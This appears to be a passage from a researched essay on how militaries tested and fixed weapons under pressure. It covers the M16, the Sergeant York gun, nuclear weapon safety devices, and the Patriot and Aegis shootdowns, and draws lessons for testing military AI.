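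Cleaning the rifle's chamber required a special brush. Stoner and Air Force marksmen had both said so by June 1963, when the rifle's project manager passed a request for one to headquarters. The Army did not sign a contract for the brushes until May 1966. In February 1968 some riflemen in Vietnam still had none, although the depots there had plenty.

### Why the Army kept issuing it

At first, the people who knew about the faults could not stop the rifle. Colt and the committee knew about the rate of fire, and the designer knew about the brush. Project managers often ordered tests and received the results without their superiors knowing a test had taken place. The M16's manager, whose job was to get rifles delivered, thought poor quality control at the factory caused the high rate of fire.

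By late 1966, ignorance no longer explains much of the Army's handling of the M16. In the reliability trials of the Army's big small-arms study, which reached the chief of staff that autumn, the M16 stopped 20.56 times per 1,000 rounds, or about once every 49 shots. The M14 stopped 4.76 times. The samples were small, and several related trials used only two M16s, one of which the testers already knew was faulty. But in October Army headquarters in Vietnam asked for help, and a technical team confirmed that the rifles were malfunctioning. The team mostly blamed the way soldiers cleaned and lubricated them.

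The chief of staff nevertheless decided in November to make the M16 the Army's standard rifle, and in December the Army decided to issue it to all its active units in Vietnam. The panel found no plan for the extra training this required. One brigade received its M16s ten days before it left for the war.

The Army did have a reason to continue. The panel believed that automatic fire from the M16 had helped units repel enemy assaults despite the malfunctions. But House members who visited Vietnam in June 1967 found that at least half of the men they interviewed had experienced serious malfunctions, and that about half preferred the M14.

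### What the House inquiry found

The House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* appeared in October 1967. The U.S. Army panel responded to each of the report's 31 findings and accepted about half. The panel agreed that officials as senior as an assistant secretary of defense had "knowingly accepted" rifles that would not pass the approved test. It also agreed that bias among the people who developed and tested weapons had made it hard for their superiors to get objective information.

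The panel rejected the subcommittee's most famous finding, that the failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence," because it had found no evidence of wilful neglect. The subcommittee had also called it "at least unethical" for the general who approved the terms of the Army's first M16 contract to take a job with the manufacturer after he retired. The panel rejected this finding too, replying that he did not appear to have broken any rule.

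The subcommittee also recommended a test by an organisation independent of the rifle programme. An evaluation group under the Secretary of Defense ran one in Panama in January 1968, and it confirmed that the chrome chamber and a redesigned shock absorber (the "buffer") helped. It also found that a newer DuPont powder was causing malfunctions, and the Pentagon suspended its use in ordinary cartridges. By then the rifle's malfunction rate had fallen to 3.4 per 1,000 rounds. The test worked well, but it came more than two years after the Army began giving the M16 to its infantry in Vietnam.

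### The Sergeant York: buying first and testing later

In 1977 the Army began a programme for a radar-guided gun to protect front-line troops from helicopters and aircraft. It wanted the gun in service within about six and a half years. Seven comparable Army weapons took an average of 12 years, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986).

To save time on the Sergeant York gun, the Army planned to put existing guns and radar on an old tank chassis and to start production before development was finished. It let two companies design competing prototypes with little supervision. Officials visited each company for two days every quarter. The Army planned to do most of the realistic testing after the first production order.

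Ford Aerospace won the contract in May 1981, although both prototypes still had many faults. The contract let the Army buy guns at a fixed price once a year for three years. Each offer expired on a set date, regardless of how well the gun worked, so an official who waited for test results risked losing a good price. This arrangement controlled costs but also encouraged officials to keep buying, and by 1983 they had ordered 146 guns.

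In 1982 the Army's testers abandoned a reliability trial of the Sergeant York because, after three attempts, the prototype was still not fit to be tested. In *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983), GAO urged the Army to make those checks before its next purchase. The Pentagon replied to GAO's warnings that the technical risks did not justify a delay and that keeping to the schedule would save money.

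In 1984 senior Pentagon officials finally refused to accept the third offer without better tests. Congress allowed more funding only if Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger certified that the Sergeant York gun met its contract specifications, Time reported.

### Four verdicts on one test

In the 1985 developmental tests, the gun met 141 of 163 specifications, or 86 percent, but it ran for only 21 hours between serious failures instead of the required 37. In the operational test, a series of mock battles, helicopters stayed beyond its range and fired on the troops it was supposed to protect. The gun was ready for use at most 64 percent of the time, against a target of 90 percent. The Army itself estimated 33 percent when it included time spent waiting for parts and paperwork.

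The Army had decided in advance that the gun would pass if it cut losses to air attack by 27 to 36 percent compared with its predecessor, the Vulcan. Four groups of officials then assessed the operational test, and GAO compared their conclusions.

| Who assessed the test | How | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Army's experimentation centre | Mainly by counting more than 1,200 chances to engage aircraft | Ineffective |
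| The Army's operational test agency | By mock battle, leaving out those in which it judged that the aircraft posed no threat | Met the target for protecting troops, but too often out of service |
| The Office of the Secretary of the Army | By mock battle | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults to fix |
| The independent test office | From the same data as the Army | A marginal improvement, ineffective and unsuitable for combat |

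The Army's verdict on the gun became more favourable as it moved up towards the people who wanted the weapon. The Pentagon disputed this interpretation, telling GAO that the final assessment used additional and more valid results. That may be true, but the independent office examined the same data and reached the opposite conclusion.

Weinberger accepted the independent verdict and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985. Ford had delivered 64 of a planned 614 guns. The Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Down a Loser* estimated that $1.8 billion had already been spent and that cancelling would save $3 billion. Weinberger may also have had a budgetary motive. The Christian Science Monitor's *Scrapping the York gun* pointed out that he needed to cut weapons spending anyway.

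The contractor, Ford, escaped fairly lightly. Its warranty covered the gun's written specifications but not its performance in realistic combat, so Ford did not have to pay for the most important failure. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989) concluded that Weinberger had apparently done the company a favour by cancelling the gun.

Two stories about the gun are better known than any of these results, but both are best treated as disputed. In the first, its turret swung towards a reviewing stand during a demonstration in February 1982 and sent senior officers running for cover. Defense Media Network reports this as fact and says there were several minor injuries. In the second, its radar mistook a fan in a latrine for a target. Adam (1987), in *The Sergeant York gun*, uses both as examples of published stories about the weapon that are not necessarily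 true. GAO does document that no sound warned the driver, whose head might be sticking out, that the turret was about to turn.

### What the 1983 law requires

Congress passed the law creating the independent test office in September 1983, nearly two years before the York was cancelled. Congress could have been responding to the gun's early troubles, but not to its cancellation. The York was one of the office's first big cases.

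The office's director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the military service that wants the weapon. POGO describes the main rules as they now stand:

- **Before full-rate production**, the director must report whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
- **Operational tests** must use weapons built to the final design in the real factory. The manufacturer may not take part.
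- **Early production** is limited, in many cases to 10 percent of the planned total. For the York that would have meant 61 guns instead of 146.
- **Live-fire tests**, which check how well a weapon destroys its targets or survives being hit, joined the office's duties in 1986 after a dispute over the Bradley armoured vehicle.

The office cannot cancel a weapon. Once it has reported, the Secretary can approve full-rate production and Congress can fund it even if the report is damning, as happened with the F-35 fighter. The report also doesn't have to come before early production. GAO objected to this in 1986 and recommended that fast-moving programmes look for major faults before building anything. It later closed the recommendation as "Not Implemented" because the York no longer existed. Missile defense went into service in 2004 before its testing was complete. After staff cuts in 2025, the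 office stopped overseeing operational tests of the XM7, the Army's new rifle, which is meant to succeed the M16.

Independent testing helps mainly by putting unwelcome results in front of people who can act on them. With the M16, a project manager could order a test, read the result and tell nobody. With the Sergeant York, Weinberger received the Army's favourable conclusion together with an unfavourable one that the Army could not edit.

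### What the two cases say about competition

The pressure behind the Army's mistakes came from a war in the M16's case and mostly from budgets and contract dates in the York's, not from a race between companies. Commercial competition mattered only indirectly, because the contest between Ford and General Dynamics had produced the low prices that made waiting look expensive. This is evidence for the pessimists, because militaries can skimp on testing for reasons of their own.

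The M16 also weakens the hopeful argument that armies will make their weapons reliable because they need them to work. Reliability was cheap for the M16, at 93 cents for the chrome and a little more for a brush, but the Army neglected it because the soldiers who needed the brush had no say in ordering it. POGO quotes a Marine who knew of at least two others who died within ten feet of the enemy with jammed rifles.

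However, the weapons failures also led to a legal check that AI companies still lacked when OpenAI shortened its safety tests in 2025. But sixteen years passed between the House subcommittee's call for an independent test of one rifle and the creation of a permanent testing office.

That check also fits the York much better than the M16. The office must oversee the most expensive programmes and may add others. The M16 started as a purchase so small that the Air Force would normally have made it without consulting Congress, and one of its worst faults came from a change of powder after the early tests. The same could easily happen with military AI. A cheap piece of software might spread through a force before anyone considers it a major programme, and its developer might change it every few weeks after it has passed its test.

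### Does independent testing delay useful weapons?

Delaying a weapon can also lead to deaths. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) points out that every month of delay leaves troops with older and less capable equipment. The M16 is a good example for people who object to testing because of the delay. A year of tropical trials in 1965 would have left infantrymen with a heavier rifle that was less effective in Vietnam, and it is hard to say whether more of them would have lived.

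But many of the missing precautions would have taken no extra time. The 1964 testers could have measured the rate of fire while they were shooting, and the Army could have ordered cleaning brushes while Colt was making the rifles. GAO also doesn't see testing as the main cause of today's long delays. It notes that successful companies test early versions with users so they can drop bad ideas quickly.

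The York program was slow even though officials skipped tests. When Weinberger cancelled it, the Army expected to have the gun in service in 1987, ten years after the program started. It took that long partly because officials kept having to add the tests they had left out. The cancellation left the Army without a weapon against Soviet aircraft and helicopters, according to Time's *Son of the Sergeant York*.

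The Army bought a rocket launcher, the Multiple Launch Rocket System, under a similar accelerated plan, but set aside time for an operational test before full-rate production. It entered service in just over six years, only four months late. The launcher was simpler, with no radar and no moving targets to hit, so the test was not the only reason it did well. The Army began full-rate production knowing that the launcher's reliability was 1 percent below the minimum.

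## Nuclear weapons: safety devices added during an arms race

The United States made its nuclear weapons much safer while it was racing the Soviet Union to build more of them, so even a race with very high stakes does not rule out safety work. But the work was slow. Engineers sometimes waited ten or twenty years for a fix they considered urgent, while bombers stood on alert carrying the older weapons.

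No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident. People still disagree about how much of that record is due to safety devices and how much to luck.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it and never at any other time. Engineers call this the always/never problem. The two demands conflict, as Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, because any switch that blocks an accidental explosion might also fail to close in a war. In the late 1950s Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, wanted missile warheads to carry a switch that stayed open until it sensed the motion of a real launch. The Army objected that an extra switch would make the warheads less reliable. Sandia's staff weakened their case by calling the devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof-off" personnel.

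The reliability objection was weaker than it sounded. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that the first bomb designers aimed for no more than one dud in 50,000, because the country had enough nuclear material for only a few bombs. In the early 1950s, with more material on the way, a joint committee relaxed the target to one in 100. A safety switch that failed once in 10,000 uses would have raised the dud rate from 1 percent to about 1.01 percent. In the race model's terms, the Army argued as if *k* were large when it was close to zero.

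### Sealed cores and one-point safety

Early bombs could not cause a nuclear explosion in a crash because crews kept the nuclear core separate until shortly before use. Five American weapons were in accidents in 1950 alone, all without that risk. In 1957 the forces began to receive "sealed-pit" weapons, which kept the core permanently inside a shell of conventional explosive. These used scarce material more efficiently and were ready at once, which suited Strategic Air Command (SAC), the nuclear bomber force. The demand for readiness thus helped create the danger that later safety devices had to control.

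Military leaders played down that danger. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower that it "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Pentagon studies from the same period put the risk higher. One estimated that for weapons loaded onto aircraft, the chance of an accidental explosion in any decade was one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100 percent for an atomic bomb.

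The first safeguard was in the design of the explosive shell. To cause a full nuclear explosion, the shell has to detonate at many points at once and squeeze the core evenly. A crash or fire would probably set it off at a single point, and a weapon is "one-point safe" if such a detonation releases almost no nuclear energy. The new sealed designs had small safety margins. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a history website, the government tested four of them in 1955, and one released as much energy as tens of tons of TNT.

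The Pentagon's first limits for sealed-pit weapons allowed a chance of nuclear detonation between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000. In 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, required that a one-point detonation have less than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a nuclear one. According to Stevens, a detonation counted as nuclear if its nuclear release exceeded the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

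### Goldsboro, 1961

One-point safety cannot help if a crash starts the bomb's own firing sequence, as happened on January 24, 1961, when a B-52 carrying two 4-megaton bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. As the aircraft came apart, cords pulled the safety pins out of the bombs, as they would in a deliberate attack. One bomb's parachute opened and its battery came on, but it did not explode because one low-voltage switch was still set to "safe". The other bomb fell without a parachute, so its arming sequence stopped earlier. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts.

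The switch on the first bomb worked, but Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, did not find this reassuring. Shorted wires and human error had set the same kind of switch to "armed" on other flights. SAC's commander had complained about the cords two years before the crash, partly for operational reasons, and a programme to remove them was under way when the bomber broke up.

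### Coded locks

The next safeguard came from a worry that people might use the weapons without authorization. In December 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases in Europe with members of Congress. At one base he saw West German fighter-bombers loaded with American nuclear bombs. He asked the young American sentry what he would do if the pilots ran out and took off without permission. The sentry wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs (Burr, 2014, *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*).

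Agnew knew that Sandia had invented a switch that closed only when it received a coded series of pulses. It could serve as a lock, with headquarters holding the code. The Joint Chiefs saw no need for such a lock, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reprints research by the National Security Archive. Some official studies in 1961 concluded that guards were enough. The services also insisted on renaming the device from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link", which sounded less like an order from civilians.

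The National Security Archive reports that President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. In May 1962 his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave him five options, the narrowest of which covered only some missiles and allied aircraft on alert. Wiesner expected the weapons to remain as reliable as before because the locks' hardware was simple. In a crisis, headquarters could give the code to the American officer on the spot, and the weapon would be as ready as before. On June 6 Kennedy chose the broadest option, according to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It covered every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those with American forces. The extra funding came to $23 million, and Wiesner scheduled the work to be finished by August 1964.

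The programme moved quickly because the hardware existed and the president wanted it, but locks came more slowly to SAC's own missiles. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman, its main land-based missile, until it had a feasibility report, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told Burr that those missiles had no locking codes until 1977.

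### Palomares, Thule and a new design

In January 1966, a B-52 on airborne alert hit its refuelling tanker above Palomares, Spain, killing seven crew members. The conventional explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion, which one-point safety was designed to prevent. The Americans removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Another bomb lay in the Mediterranean until April. On January 21, 1968, a B-52 crashed near Thule air base in Greenland, killing one crew member. Fire destroyed all four of its bombs and contaminated the ice. The next day, the United States permanently ended its flights of nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert.

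In March 1968 Walske set limits for the whole weapon. The chance of a nuclear detonation before anyone sent the arming signal could not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any single accident.

Nobody could prove from experience that a weapon met those limits. If 100 weapons went through crashes and fires without a nuclear explosion, the true risk per accident could still be as high as 3 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence level), or 30,000 times Walske's limit. Sandia's engineers therefore burned and crushed weapon parts to see what they would do. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and impacts forced switches closed. The design that came out of this work has four principles:

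- **Isolation.** A strong metal barrier surrounds the detonators and their firing equipment and keeps stray electricity out.
- **Incompatibility.** Arming signals can pass the barrier only through a "strong link", a mechanical switch that opens the way for one complicated pattern of pulses. An accident is very unlikely to produce that pattern, and a wrong one locks the switch permanently.
- **Inoperability.** A "weak link" is a part the weapon needs in order to fire, made to fail early. In a fire it melts well before the barrier or the strong link gives way, so the weapon is dead before its protection is gone.
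- **Independence.** Two safety systems that each fail once in a thousand accidents will both fail once in a million, as long as the same accident cannot defeat both.

With this design, engineers do not have to foresee every crash. They have to know the order in which the parts will fail.

### Why the fixes took so long

The first weapon with the full design was the B61-5 bomb in 1977, according to Sandia National Laboratories. By 1990, more than twenty years after Sandia first recommended the design, only half the stockpile had it. The Air Force also chose to bypass the strong link on some B61-5s, using a switch on the bomb's case, because the ageing F-4 fighters that carried them in Europe could not send the coded pattern in flight.

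In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that seven air-delivered weapons were unsafe enough to need retirement or modification. He got "mostly delaying actions" in reply, according to a history by Stevens published by the National Security Archive (2022). Sandia's engineers took a board of burned weapon parts to Washington, where the Pentagon official in charge of the stockpile, Donald Cotter, reportedly told them, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." Cotter had once worked at Sandia and helped promote the coded locks there, so he is unlikely to have objected out of ignorance, but he was now responsible for the weapons his former colleagues wanted to retire or modify.

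A joint review in the mid-1970s could not establish how unsafe any weapon was in some kinds of accident. Because there had been no accidental explosion, senior officials chose to study the problem further and improve the stockpile gradually. Sandia then named four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but a Sandia review completed in 1987 still listed all four weapons as a concern.

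The weapons laboratories, like the soldiers, were slow to accept safety changes. Weaver writes that the laboratories were reluctant to take on the cost of modifying old weapons, and Stevens remembers design teams at Sandia who resented having safety switches imposed on them. Some safety improvements also reduced a weapon's military capability. In the 1980s safety experts wanted a less sensitive explosive in the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles. The Navy overruled them because that explosive was heavier and would have meant a shorter range or fewer warheads on each missile.

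Sandia could warn that a weapon was dangerous, but it could not take one off an aircraft, which required political pressure. Senior officials in the Pentagon and the Energy Department avoided questions about the SRAM, a nuclear missile carried by bombers, until Senator John Glenn took an interest, laboratory directors testified to Congress and the Washington Post exposed the problem. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned the missile from bombers on peacetime alert. The Cold War was ending, which must have made the decision easier.

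### Two theories of accidents

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to compare two explanations of this record. One of them, high reliability theory, holds that organisations can run dangerous technology with very few accidents if their leaders put safety first, provide backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. The theory's supporters think a well-designed organisation can make up for human weakness. They do not expect people to be perfectly rational, as Sagan notes in a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019).

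Normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, is gloomier. In some systems the parts affect one another in ways nobody expected, and too quickly for anyone to step in, so a serious accident will happen sooner or later. Backups can add to the danger because they are extra parts that can interact with the rest. (Jeffrey Ding's later theory looks instead at how militaries buy and develop software.)

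The backup for the early-warning radar at Thule was itself dangerous. SAC kept a B-52 over the base at all hours so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviets had attacked the base. But this put nuclear bombs and a crash risk next to the radar. If the bomber had hit the station, headquarters might have lost both the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it at the same moment. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, officers received a report that a missile was on its way from Cuba to Florida. Radar operators had mistaken a test tape for a real attack, and this became clear only when no explosion occurred.

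Sagan concluded that the evidence fits normal accidents theory better than high reliability theory. The evidence shows that close calls were more common than the public knew and that official confidence was unjustified. It cannot show that an accidental nuclear explosion was likely, because high reliability theorists can attribute the clean record to good management and normal accidents theorists can attribute it to luck. The long delays are a problem for high reliability theory, because the officials who controlled the stockpile did not put safety first. But Sandia's engineers kept looking for faults in their own work, much as high reliability theorists recommend. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) doubt that lessons from high reliability research apply to complex, high-risk systems at all.

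### Confidence and nuclear AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that the more confident states are that they could retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack (a secure "second strike"), the less likely they are to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems. AI might spot a missile launch sooner or keep an unmanned submarine at sea for years. But there are no real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, and the system could fail in unpredicted ways. A state that trusts its existing forces gains little by taking these risks, but one that fears losing its weapons in a first strike might take them. Horowitz suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan could be tempted. He also points to Russia's interest in unmanned nuclear weapons such as Poseidon, a long-range torpedo.

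He thinks the danger is greatest when a technology is new and people overrate it. Operators are then prone to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly dismissed a computer warning of an American attack. An officer who trusted the computer more might have passed the warning on.

Horowitz admits that there is hardly any evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces. Cold War history partly supports his argument, since SAC kept armed bombers in the air for fear of losing them on the ground. But by the 1970s the United States also had missile submarines that were hard to find, and it still kept bombers on runway alert with weapons that Sandia considered unsafe. A secure second strike removed one reason for taking risks, but the cost of new weapons and officials' reluctance to admit a fault remained.

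The argument is less reassuring about other weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance, so AI adds little. Conventional forces must repeatedly find moving targets, hit them and check the result, and the faster side has an advantage. They also have no equivalent of a second strike from submarines, so a commander whose air defences are about to be overwhelmed will be more tempted to switch on a system that has not passed its tests.

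Other weapons also lack most of what made nuclear weapons safer. Presidents rarely take a personal interest in a drone's safety devices, and a faulty drone is unlikely to contaminate an ally's farmland and attract international press. Sandia's engineers often spent their whole careers on the same problem, while the officers they dealt with moved on every few years. The engineers could also heat a weak link in an oven and measure the temperature at which it failed, but nobody can test a neural network this way.

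## Patriot and Aegis: automated weapons that shot down the wrong aircraft

Two American air defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, are the closest historical match to military AI. Patriot is the Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Aegis tracks aircraft for a Navy warship and helps the crew choose and fire weapons. Both run on software, went through formal tests, and can engage a target with very little human action. Their faults are easier to trace than a machine learning system's because Patriot and Aegis follow rules that engineers wrote.

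Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few aircraft flew high enough to confuse Safeguard, and commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Hawley recalls that when Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use the automatic mode. But crews switched it on in the Gulf War of 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step.

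### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never fired, because its computer was searching for the Scud in the wrong place.

When Patriot's radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be at the next radar pulse. It then examines only a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time, and the General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the computer handled time. (This is GAO under its former name.)

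The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To convert the count to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1. Binary numbers cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third exactly, and the computer kept only the first 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that each tick came out too short by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ seconds, or about 0.0000000954 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

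- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks
- 3,600,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 seconds = about 0.343 seconds
- 0.343 seconds × 2,000 metres per second = about 687 metres

The General Accounting Office's own figures show how the error grew.

| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
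| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply that the Scud was flying at about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere the office gives a speed of 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The difference matters little, because Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, after about 20 hours. If 137 metres was half the gate's width, the gate at Dhahran had shifted at least two gate-widths away from the Scud.

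Skeel, a computer scientist, found this explanation odd because tracking depends on the time between two pulses, and if both times are slightly short, the errors almost cancel out. An upgrade stopped them from cancelling. While adapting Patriot to fast ballistic missiles for the Gulf conflict, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the time, but they used it in only some of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the whole accumulated error went into the prediction.

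A correct clock might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all.

### Why the corrected software came too late

Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft, moving often and running for only a few hours in each place. In the Gulf, batteries stayed put and ran for days. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The crew could have removed the error by restarting every few hours, but nobody told them how often to do it.

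American commanders had also decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot project office in Alabama learned from Israeli data that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials there assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they did not work out when the error would become fatal. They could have calculated with simple arithmetic that, at that rate, the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours.

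On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, and the Army blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. According to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), Army documents show that the tape had reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates could be right if the tape then took two days to reach the battery.

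The project office therefore wrote the fix quickly, within five days of receiving the data, but it lacked basic knowledge of how soldiers were using the system. A one-line instruction to restart every 12 hours would have done as much good as the new software.

### Friendly fire in 2003

During the 2003 US-led invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

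The first was a British Tornado jet, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) identifies several causes:

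- The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
- The Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which should have answered Patriot's radio signal with a code, had failed without warning the pilots.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
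- The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course enough for the software to reclassify it.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon test chief, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot may have thought the battery was Iraqi and that he "did the right thing" (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*).

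After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a check before each shot. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer in charge meant only to prepare when he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile flew towards the false target, searched for something to hit, and struck a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

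The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Missiles usually arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot had just stopped nine missiles, yet the Air Force restricted it faster than any AI company's pause came about in 2026. The Air Force had a strong reason to act because its own pilots were flying over the same batteries.

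Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates that fratricides, the killing of one's own or allied forces by mistake, made up two of 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18 percent. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in a month, so the same two mistakes amount to roughly one shootdown per 20,000 flights. If every flight had run the same risk, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had about a 5 percent chance of producing even one shootdown. The Army would therefore have learned very little from a successful trial of that size about a war with some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

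### What testers knew and crews did not

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot's software misclassifying targets, but the Army did not fully fix this in later upgrades or teach crews about it. The Defense Science Board found that the identification equipment had also performed badly in many training exercises, and it "remains puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

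Crews' instructors taught them the opposite lesson, and the result was automation bias. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." After the apparent success of 1991, the Army cut crews' training and put less experienced people in the control stations. Officers trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and the Army admitted in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

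Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the automatic mode, but it had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

The independent test office had existed for twenty years by then. A bad test result for the Sergeant York had reached a Defense Secretary who could cancel the gun. Patriot's bad results were harder to act on because they concerned the software and the crew together, and officials could dismiss them as training problems to fix later. In 2006 the Army tested an upgrade that was supposed to correct the faults of 2003, and Hawley's team found that similar mistakes were "all-too-frequent". The team then came under "enormous pressure" to support releasing the upgrade and leaving the fixes for later. The Army's evaluator could require the programme manager to correct faulty equipment, but it had no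 authority over the commands that trained the crews.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter coming to attack. The aircraft did not answer the ship's warnings, and the captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. He ordered two missiles fired, and they killed all 290 people on the airliner.

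The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew had believed.

| | Recorded data | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the captain fired | Descending |
| Identification signal | Only the type that airliners use | Also a military code that Iranian F-14s used |
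| Route | Inside a commercial air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from its centre | Suspiciously far from the centre |

The false military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had pointed the identification equipment at Bandar Abbas and did not move it as the airliner flew away. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the mistake about altitude the most puzzling of all. Aegis showed altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling. The operators had to remember or write down earlier readings and compare them during a battle.

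Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had foreseen this difficulty in the mid-1970s. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Jaffe had served on ships with similar equipment in the Vietnam War, and he remembers "literally screaming" at his boss about it. The display did not have this indicator in 1988. Crowe concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed", but recommended studying a way for the large screen to show "ascending" or "descending".

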